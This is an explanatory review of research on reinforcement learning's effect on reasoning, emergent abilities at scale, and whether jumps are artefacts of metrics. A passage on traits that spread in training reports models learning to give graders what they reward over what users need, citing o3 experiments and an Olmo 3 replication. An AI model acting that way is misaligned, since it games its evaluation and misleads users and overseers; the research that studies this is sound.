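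Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it could solve new pairs and longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative results based on pass@k hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well, because it has little left to gain on them.

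*OMEGA* (2025) and two later papers found that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69 per cent on the individual skills but rarely solved problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not carry over to combined tasks. For instance, a software agent that can search a database and update a calendar may still need practice at using the search result to decide what to put in the calendar.

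Studies disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought none, even though the model could solve every part separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the string experiment. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model might sometimes get right by chance, while chains of three to five parts may have been too long for the model to get even one right.

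Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with solving longer problems of the same kind. They study Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and draw each solution as a tree. For example, (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) and ((2 + 3) × 4) + 5 use the same four numbers but have trees of different shapes. Tracking success for each shape lets them distinguish new structure from greater length.

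Much of the disagreement comes from treating "stronger" and "new" as opposites. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. Adding two 20-digit numbers takes 20 column sums. If a model gets each column right 60 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.6^20, or about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on shorter sums raises its accuracy per column to 95 per cent, it gets the whole sum right 36 per cent of the time. The model has only improved at something it could already do, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach.

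### Varying what the base model has seen

The best way to settle what reinforcement learning adds is to control everything the model learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then put it into a setting such as a zoo or a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

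Zhang and colleagues pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This matches what Yue and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent, depending on how difficult the training problems were. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts. This training also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training problems that were too easy left the model little to learn,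 while those that were too hard produced almost no successes to reward.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the base model had seen of a second setting. When simple two-operation problems in that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. When they made up 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. A small amount of pretraining data can therefore determine whether later training works, and that data would be very hard to find if the model had been trained on the web. In a third experiment, they added mid-training, a stage of next-token training on problems of intermediate difficulty. With the same total computing, adding this stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

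These experiments explain most of the conflict in the earlier results, but they used tiny models and a single kind of problem. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reaches a similar conclusion in another artificial setting, where a model learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. So reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base model does in practice, at least when the base model knows the individual steps. Such an ability is both directly trained, because developers rewarded its results, and generalised, because the method was not in the examples.

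### Traits that spread without being the target

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce behaviour that developers never meant to reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

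A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts has some trait, such as checking the answer before giving it. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of R₁ and the others R₀, so the expected reward is J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. If training changes p by adjusting a number z, with p = σ(z) and σ the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, then

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

The trait spreads whenever attempts that have it receive more reward than attempts that don't, whatever the developers intended. It spreads very slowly while almost no attempts have it, which is also why rare methods are hard to reinforce.

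Suppose the developers have enough computing power for 1,000 updates. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task benefits from all 1,000. If they divide them evenly among 100 tasks, each such trick benefits from only 10, but a strategy that helps on every task and carries over from one to the next still benefits from all 1,000. Checking one's work is one such strategy. Another is working out what the grader rewards and producing it, which works on any task with a grader but may not give users what they need.

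The evidence that this second strategy spreads is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 for a course project and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model favour its grader, though it doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 is a different model with different training.

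## The evidence that some abilities appear only in large models

The case for emergence at scale rests on comparing models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made this case in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of published results, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score on a task against the number of computing operations used to train it. Scores stay close to the level expected from guessing up to some scale, then rise well above it, a more striking pattern than their definition of emergence requires. Guessing would score 25 per cent on a test with four options per question and almost nothing on addition.

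### Thresholds for addition and other tasks

Addition was one of the first examples. The table gives the scores that Brown and colleagues reported for five of their eight GPT-3 models, with the training compute that Wei and colleagues list for each.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Two-digit sums, 50 examples in prompt | Three-digit sums, 50 examples in prompt | Three-digit sums, no examples |
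|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.25% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% | 80.4% | 34.2% |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. The score first rises at that size, but the model still got about 11 sums in 12 wrong. The ability to do four- and five-digit sums appeared only in the 175-billion-parameter model, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, which got just 25.5 per cent of the four-digit additions right. That model used nearly 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and OpenAI tested nothing in between, so it's unclear from the scores whether accuracy jumped or climbed steadily.

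The thresholds for other tasks vary widely. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. A scratchpad is where a model writes intermediate steps.

| Ability | Model family | Compute at threshold (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| Following instructions, after fine-tuning | FLAN, based on LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
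| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

Wei later extended the catalogue in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The total overstates the number of independent findings because it counts 51 MMLU subjects separately. These subjects share a format, so a model that can't handle multiple-choice questions will fail all of them. For 44 of the subjects, the ability appears in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the next smaller Chinchilla has only 7 billion parameters. Another 67 entries come from BIG-bench, where two researchers sorted 210 tasks by hand because "near-random" has no exact definition. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task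 were emergent, though arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent less often than they had expected.

### The Word in Context test

Word in Context (WiC) gives a model two sentences and asks whether a word has the same meaning in both, such as "bank" in one sentence about a river and another about a loan. GPT-3's largest model scored 49.4 per cent with 32 examples in the prompt, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, and none worked well. BERT-Large, a far smaller Google model fine-tuned on the task, scored 69.6 per cent.

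GPT-3 reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token, whereas BERT learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design hurt its performance on tasks that involve going back over a passage or comparing two passages. They thought a model that reads in both directions might do better, and suggested building one of GPT-3's size.

Chinchilla also failed the test, after about 5 × 10^23 FLOPs of training, but further scaling was enough. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3, scored well above chance after 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's total. The 62-billion-parameter version did not, although it trained on the same number of tokens, so the improvement probably came from the extra parameters and the compute they required.

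A failure at the largest available size is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. But Brown and colleagues may have been right that a model that reads in both directions would need less scale. BERT-Large did the task at a tiny fraction of PaLM's size. However, it had been trained directly on WiC examples, so its score doesn't show how much reading in both directions helped.

### Techniques that help only large models

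Wei and colleagues also call a technique "emergent" if it improves large models but does nothing for small ones or harms them. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case. On maths word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOPs or more. It made a big difference in the largest models, and *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports a 57 per cent solve rate on the GSM8K problems with this technique.

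In one early study, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 68 billion. Scale also mattered when measuring how well a model can judge whether its own answers are correct. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true became the better method only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

The scratchpad result is an exception. Researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit sums, and this began to help at only 40 million parameters. A GPT-3 model more than 300 times that size could barely add three-digit numbers. Unlike GPT-3, the LaMDA models were trained directly on addition, so the scale at which addition appears depends heavily on how a model is trained.

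### Why the thresholds move

Wei and colleagues say that an ability does not appear at the same scale in every model. On the arithmetic test they plotted, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and LaMDA at about 10^23. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters and slightly less compute than GPT-3. They suggest that PaLM had better data, including more code and more languages, and that splitting numbers into single digits helped. Nobody tested these explanations one by one, because retraining the models would have cost too much.

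Better methods can also lower the model size at which an ability appears. Soon after the study in which instruction tuning hurt small models, other researchers made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger ones.

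Wei and colleagues offer only partial explanations for the thresholds. A problem that takes many steps in sequence may need a network with at least that many layers, and a model may need enough parameters to store the facts that a knowledge test covers. They also noticed that on six tasks the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, which fits the later argument that the jumps come from the choice of metric.

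### Taking the examples out of the prompt

Most of the tasks in the survey were tested with worked examples in the prompt. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that such examples act as a kind of training, so success with them doesn't show that the model already had the ability. It attributes the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

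The study tested 20 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 22 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks were ones that earlier work had called emergent in GPT-3, seven were chosen at random from BIG-bench, and the last was GSM8K. The main test used base models with no examples in the prompt, which rules out in-context learning and instruction tuning.

Base models often respond to a multiple-choice question by inventing more options, so Lu and colleagues rewrote the questions as sentences to complete. For most tasks, they counted an answer as correct if its meaning was closer to the right option than to any other. They also tried having the models answer with a single letter, and checked the scoring by reading 50 answers per task themselves. When they gave examples to instruction-tuned models, they reproduced the earlier findings, so their set-up could detect emergence.

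GPT-3's largest base model beat chance on ten of the 14 tasks, but its scores on seven of these were predictable from smaller models. Of the other three, only a test of knowledge about Hinduism showed a clear gain. The gains on common misconceptions and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, were under 5 percentage points. One task from the comparison group, on the grammar of nonsense words, also showed a clear and unpredictable gain, so there were two clear cases and two marginal ones among the 22 tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that the clear cases test recall and grammar, and conclude that there was no sign of emergent reasoning.

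The test has weaknesses. Lu and colleagues had only three smaller GPT models to predict from, and these came from different developers and had different training data. One of the 14 tasks, modified arithmetic, can't be done without examples, as they acknowledge when they leave it out of a later comparison. So GPT-3's failure on it doesn't show whether the model could calculate.

The ability to do ordinary addition seems to emerge with scale, even without examples in the prompt. Without them, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 1.4 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 34.2 per cent at 175 billion. Examples more than doubled the larger model's score, but they don't account for its lead over the smaller one.

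Lu and colleagues also propose that instruction tuning works by triggering in-context learning without examples. They gave examples to GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, but not to Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat chance or neither did. This fits their proposal, but it would also happen if some tasks were easier than others for any model. A follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), compares instruction-tuned models with their base versions and concludes that scale makes models better at drawing on their pretraining data.

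### Whether in-context learning is itself emergent

In-context learning, however, also depends on scale. Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models could remove stray characters from words, for example by turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". With 100 examples in the prompt, the smallest model got 0.1 per cent right, the 13-billion-parameter model 27 per cent and the largest 67 per cent. The largest model got 8 per cent right without examples. Lu and colleagues agree that in-context learning improves markedly with scale.

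The two sides debated this on the web forum LessWrong, in *linkpost are emergent abilities in large language models*. One commenter called rapid in-context learning the main emergent ability of language models. One of the paper's authors replied that in-context learning grows predictably with model size, so it is not emergent in Wei's sense and gives no reason to expect unknown abilities such as deception or planning to follow. The commenter also thought the finding was cause for more worry, because clever prompts might bring out many more abilities from existing models.

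Even when in-context learning improves gradually with scale, researchers can't always predict when a model will become able to do a particular task. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which supports Lu and colleagues, describes in-context learning as growing more powerful with scale until it can solve a given task. Predicting that point would require knowing how much in-context learning the task needs. Scale is also not the only influence, since Berti and colleagues note that in-context learning can appear partway through training and then fade.

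Lu and colleagues make a good case that examples in the prompt produced many of the abilities in the catalogue. But under Wei's basic definition, an ability is still emergent if large models show it when given examples and smaller models fail with the same examples. The result explains how large models do some of these tasks more than it refutes the claim that small models can't do them.

### Small models that pass the old thresholds

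Many of the thresholds from 2022 no longer hold. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 98.5 to 100 per cent of simple additions without instruction tuning or fine-tuning on arithmetic. MMLU's threshold also fell when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on similar questions.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters can now reason step by step. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and Liu, 2025) describes a model with 950 million parameters that matches or beats the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests.

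A model with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. At six operations per parameter per token, Qwen3-0.6B would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs if it was trained on all 36 trillion tokens of the Qwen3 data. That equals the compute at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA. MobileLLM-R1 was pretrained on only 4.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, so it is well below the LaMDA threshold in both parameters and compute. However, its developers trained it to reason, whereas LaMDA had only worked examples in its prompt.

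Applied studies still report new thresholds. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) found that having models check their own answers brought meaningful benefits only above 14 billion parameters. This is weak evidence for a sharp threshold, because the check also raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 0.348 to 0.397.

Addition needs almost no scale. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on numbers split into digits, and it did well on the four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 had struggled with. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that an AI agent designed with just five parameters. It added pairs of ten-digit numbers correctly in all 10,010 tests, producing the answer one digit at a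 time and using its earlier output to work out each carry. This network can only add, whereas GPT-3 needed billions of parameters because it had to learn addition from general text, along with everything else it learned.

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Han, Liu and Sun (2024) found that the number of parameters the best open base models needed for a given level of performance across five benchmarks halved about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model with 14 billion parameters would match a 175-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

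Knowledge of facts has not followed this trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 models with public weights and found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points. If Han and colleagues' trend also held for facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year, but they gained nothing. Better training has evidently improved small models' reasoning without giving them room for more facts. The test of knowledge about Hinduism, the only clear survivor among the 14 abilities that Lu and colleagues re-examined, depends on this kind of recall.

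## The argument that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric

The thresholds in Wei and colleagues' catalogue come from scores that stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule can produce this pattern. On this account, models improve steadily as they grow, but a rule that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides most of the improvement until it is well advanced.

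Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent" for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, which is stricter than Wei's basic definition. Their argument is about the shape of the curve, not about whether large models can do things that small ones can't. Nobody disputes that they can, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2022, warning that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small gains look like emergence. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into a formula, extended it to multiple choice and tested it.

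### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument starts from the loss. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, which means that

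p = e^(−loss)

As the model grows, p rises gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and the evaluator uses exact match. The model scores only if it gets every token right. If it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L

An evaluator who counts the wrong tokens instead will find, on average,

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, while exact match stays low and then rises steeply. The table shows both measures for five-token answers, and exact match for ten-token answers.

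| Chance p of each correct token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 60% |

In a five-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first step adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 42. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that something had changed inside the model during the second step.

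Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because each question has only one choice to get right. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. Here it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the correct option, so it improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

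*From Approximation to Emergence* states the general principle that applying a cut-off to a smoothly changing hidden quantity can produce a jump. The average score on a whole test, however, jumps only if many questions reach their tipping points at about the same model size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average will climb gradually even though each question is all or nothing.

### Small tests and missing models

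A small test can make a low score look like zero. A model with p = 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that it gets none right is

(1 − 0.5^10)^100 ≈ 0.91

With 100 questions, an evaluator would therefore record a score of zero about 91 per cent of the time and might conclude that the model lacks the ability entirely. With 10,000 questions, the model would average about ten correct answers, and the chance of a zero would be less than 1 in 10,000. Counting wrong tokens needs far less data, because 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens, about half of them correct, which is plenty for estimating p.

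Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can detect, which they set at one divided by the number of questions. They also attribute apparent jumps to the small number of large models. If a family has no models between the size that mostly fails and the size that mostly succeeds, even gradual improvement will look sudden.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, raised the resolution without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate as successes divided by attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero. These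 rates rose steadily with model size.

Success rates this low are easy to confuse with luck. In a task that involved naming a film from a string of emojis, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by accident. They also left out multiple-choice tests, where guessing would mask any small improvement. These precautions make their results good evidence that a score that stays at zero can hide real progress. The results don't show that the small models could do the tasks in any useful sense, since a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is not reliable.

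### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored two ways

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 then available through OpenAI's interface: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

The researchers then scored the same answers in two ways. As models got larger, exact-match scores jumped on problems whose correct answers had four or five digits. But performance improved steadily when measured by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. Because the answers were identical, only the scoring could explain the difference.

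They also generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

Berti and colleagues find these results less convincing than they look. The edit-distance curves are uneven in places, and Schaeffer and colleagues say their data "qualitatively" match the formula but give no error bounds or statistical test. The plot that shows exact match improving smoothly has a logarithmic vertical axis, which visually compresses the rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The choice of models is also a weakness, because the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and almost any curve through only four points looks plausible.

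Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The size of the error would matter on an invoice, but it matters less to a researcher who wants to know how much of the procedure a model has learned, because three correct digits out of four are evidence of partial learning.

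### The BIG-bench results

Outside researchers could not test PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that a jump should show up under every reasonable metric if the ability really appears suddenly, but under only a few if the metric creates the jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps using an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under two metrics, exact match and the standard multiple-choice grade.

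The first result depends on a strict cut-off. Berti and colleagues report that a case counted as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an emergence score of 8.5, although most people would call the step from 20 to 90 a jump. The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics overall. They are the obvious ways to mark short answers and multiple-choice questions, so they would account for many of the emergent cases even if the choice of metric did not cause the jumps.

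Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, which gives up to 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). A few would probably show a jump by chance. This is a good reason to distrust an isolated jump on a small test, but not the large rise in GPT-3's three-digit addition, which OpenAI measured on 2,000 sums.

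Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, because BIG-bench had published their outputs. When they used the Brier score to rescore four multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three successes, because one of the tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric.

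*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises the more serious objection that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the task. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that always gives each option a quarter has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, but both ignore the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

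The paper calculates the equivalent baseline for each of the four LaMDA tasks and finds that only the largest model beats it. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores, but the guess is reasonable, because without it the smallest model's score on the Swahili task would be implausibly good.

Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its probabilities became less extreme, which improved its loss without helping it choose the correct option. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved apart only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at the same point. Much of the smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore have come from small models becoming less confident in their guesses. The LaMDA test is the weakest evidence from language models, and it doesn't establish that the ability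 to choose correctly grew gradually.

### Producing jumps on purpose

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they replaced average error with a metric of their own, the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

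They got the same effect with two kinds of network that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose in the ordinary way. When a network had to classify several characters correctly to get any credit, a jump appeared, much as p^L would predict.

These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump in networks that are improving steadily, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they accept that others may be real.

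### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. One mistake can make several digits wrong. A model that fails to carry when adding 457 and 345 will answer 792 instead of 802, with two digits wrong.

Dependence between token errors can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a model gets all five tokens right on half the questions and all five wrong on the other half. Its average chance of a correct token is 0.5 and its average number of wrong tokens is 2.5, as in the first row of the table above, but its exact-match score is 50 per cent instead of 3 per cent. For a model like this, a jump in exact match would mean an equally large jump in the share of correct tokens. The more errors cluster on the same questions, the less of a jump the choice of metric can explain.

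Hu and colleagues avoid this assumption by multiplying the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. For a model that samples its answer one token at a time, this product is the exact probability of writing the correct sequence. To get a simple curve from it, they have to assume instead that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues also simplify by treating every token as equally hard and ignoring answers that are too long or too short.

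The argument also makes a bigger assumption, that p rises smoothly. The evidence for smooth scaling comes mainly from the average loss over all kinds of text, which is weak evidence about the digits of a sum. That average also falls far too slowly to account for the jumps. If the loss on an answer fell only as fast as Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts for ordinary text, exact match would need about a 10^23-fold increase in parameters to rise from 5 to 95 per cent. GPT-3 went from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit sums with a 13-fold increase. The loss on those digits must therefore have fallen much faster than the average, and the scaling law for text gives no reason to expect that faster fall to be smooth.

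GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check. If every answer to a three-digit sum had three tokens, then by the formula p would be the cube root of the exact-match score.

| Parameters | Exact match on three-digit sums | Implied chance p per token |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.93 |

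The implied p rises much less sharply than exact match, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but it still speeds up. A fivefold increase in size, from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, adds 0.03 to p, and the next doubling adds 0.23. Assuming four tokens per answer gives the same pattern. The estimate is crude, because some digits are harder than others and the smallest models got only a handful of sums right. Still, it suggests that exact match exaggerated the jump without creating all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen p speed up in their own data, because they had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

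Hu and colleagues tested the formula more carefully. If it is right and the loss follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the success rate should also fall as a power law in model size, giving a straight line on logarithmic axes. They found nearly straight lines for writing code, naming films from emojis and working out dates. On the first two, an ordinary test would have shown small models scoring at or near zero, so the formula explains some apparent jumps well.

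They then tried eight tasks in which the model has to infer an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, and the growth sped up as the models got larger. The other three were too hard for the smallest models, so their curves are incomplete. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several steps slows improvement on a task relative to a single power law, so it can't explain this acceleration. Suppose that the negative logarithm of the success rate on each step falls as its own power law. The total for the whole task is the sum of these terms, and the fast-falling ones soon become negligible, so the slowest-falling one limits progress. A need for several correct steps can still keep a score near zero for a long time.

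### Wei's reply

Wei answered the argument in his 2023 blog post. He first argues that people want exact answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure the behaviour they care about.

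Koyejo used almost the same example to defend partial credit. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. A score of zero would not show that a model answering 376 to 100 + 278 was off by only 2.

Both are right, because they are answering different questions. Wei is right about when an ability becomes useful, since a model that gets 3 per cent of sums right is no use as a calculator and one that gets nearly all of them right is. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute whether the model changed suddenly, which Wei's point doesn't settle and partial credit is better suited to measuring. They also note that human judgement may have thresholds, in which case people could experience a gradual improvement as a sudden one.

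Wei's second point is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In one BIG-bench task, models convert text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. LaMDA's loss on this task has a large kink at the model size where its score starts to rise sharply. This is a strong reply because the derivation assumes a smooth loss, so exact match can't fully explain a jump where the loss itself bends sharply.

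The same data partly support the argument that the jumps come from the metric, since the loss on all six tasks that Wei and colleagues plotted was already improving while the scores were flat. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to improve faster at about the model size where the score began to rise.

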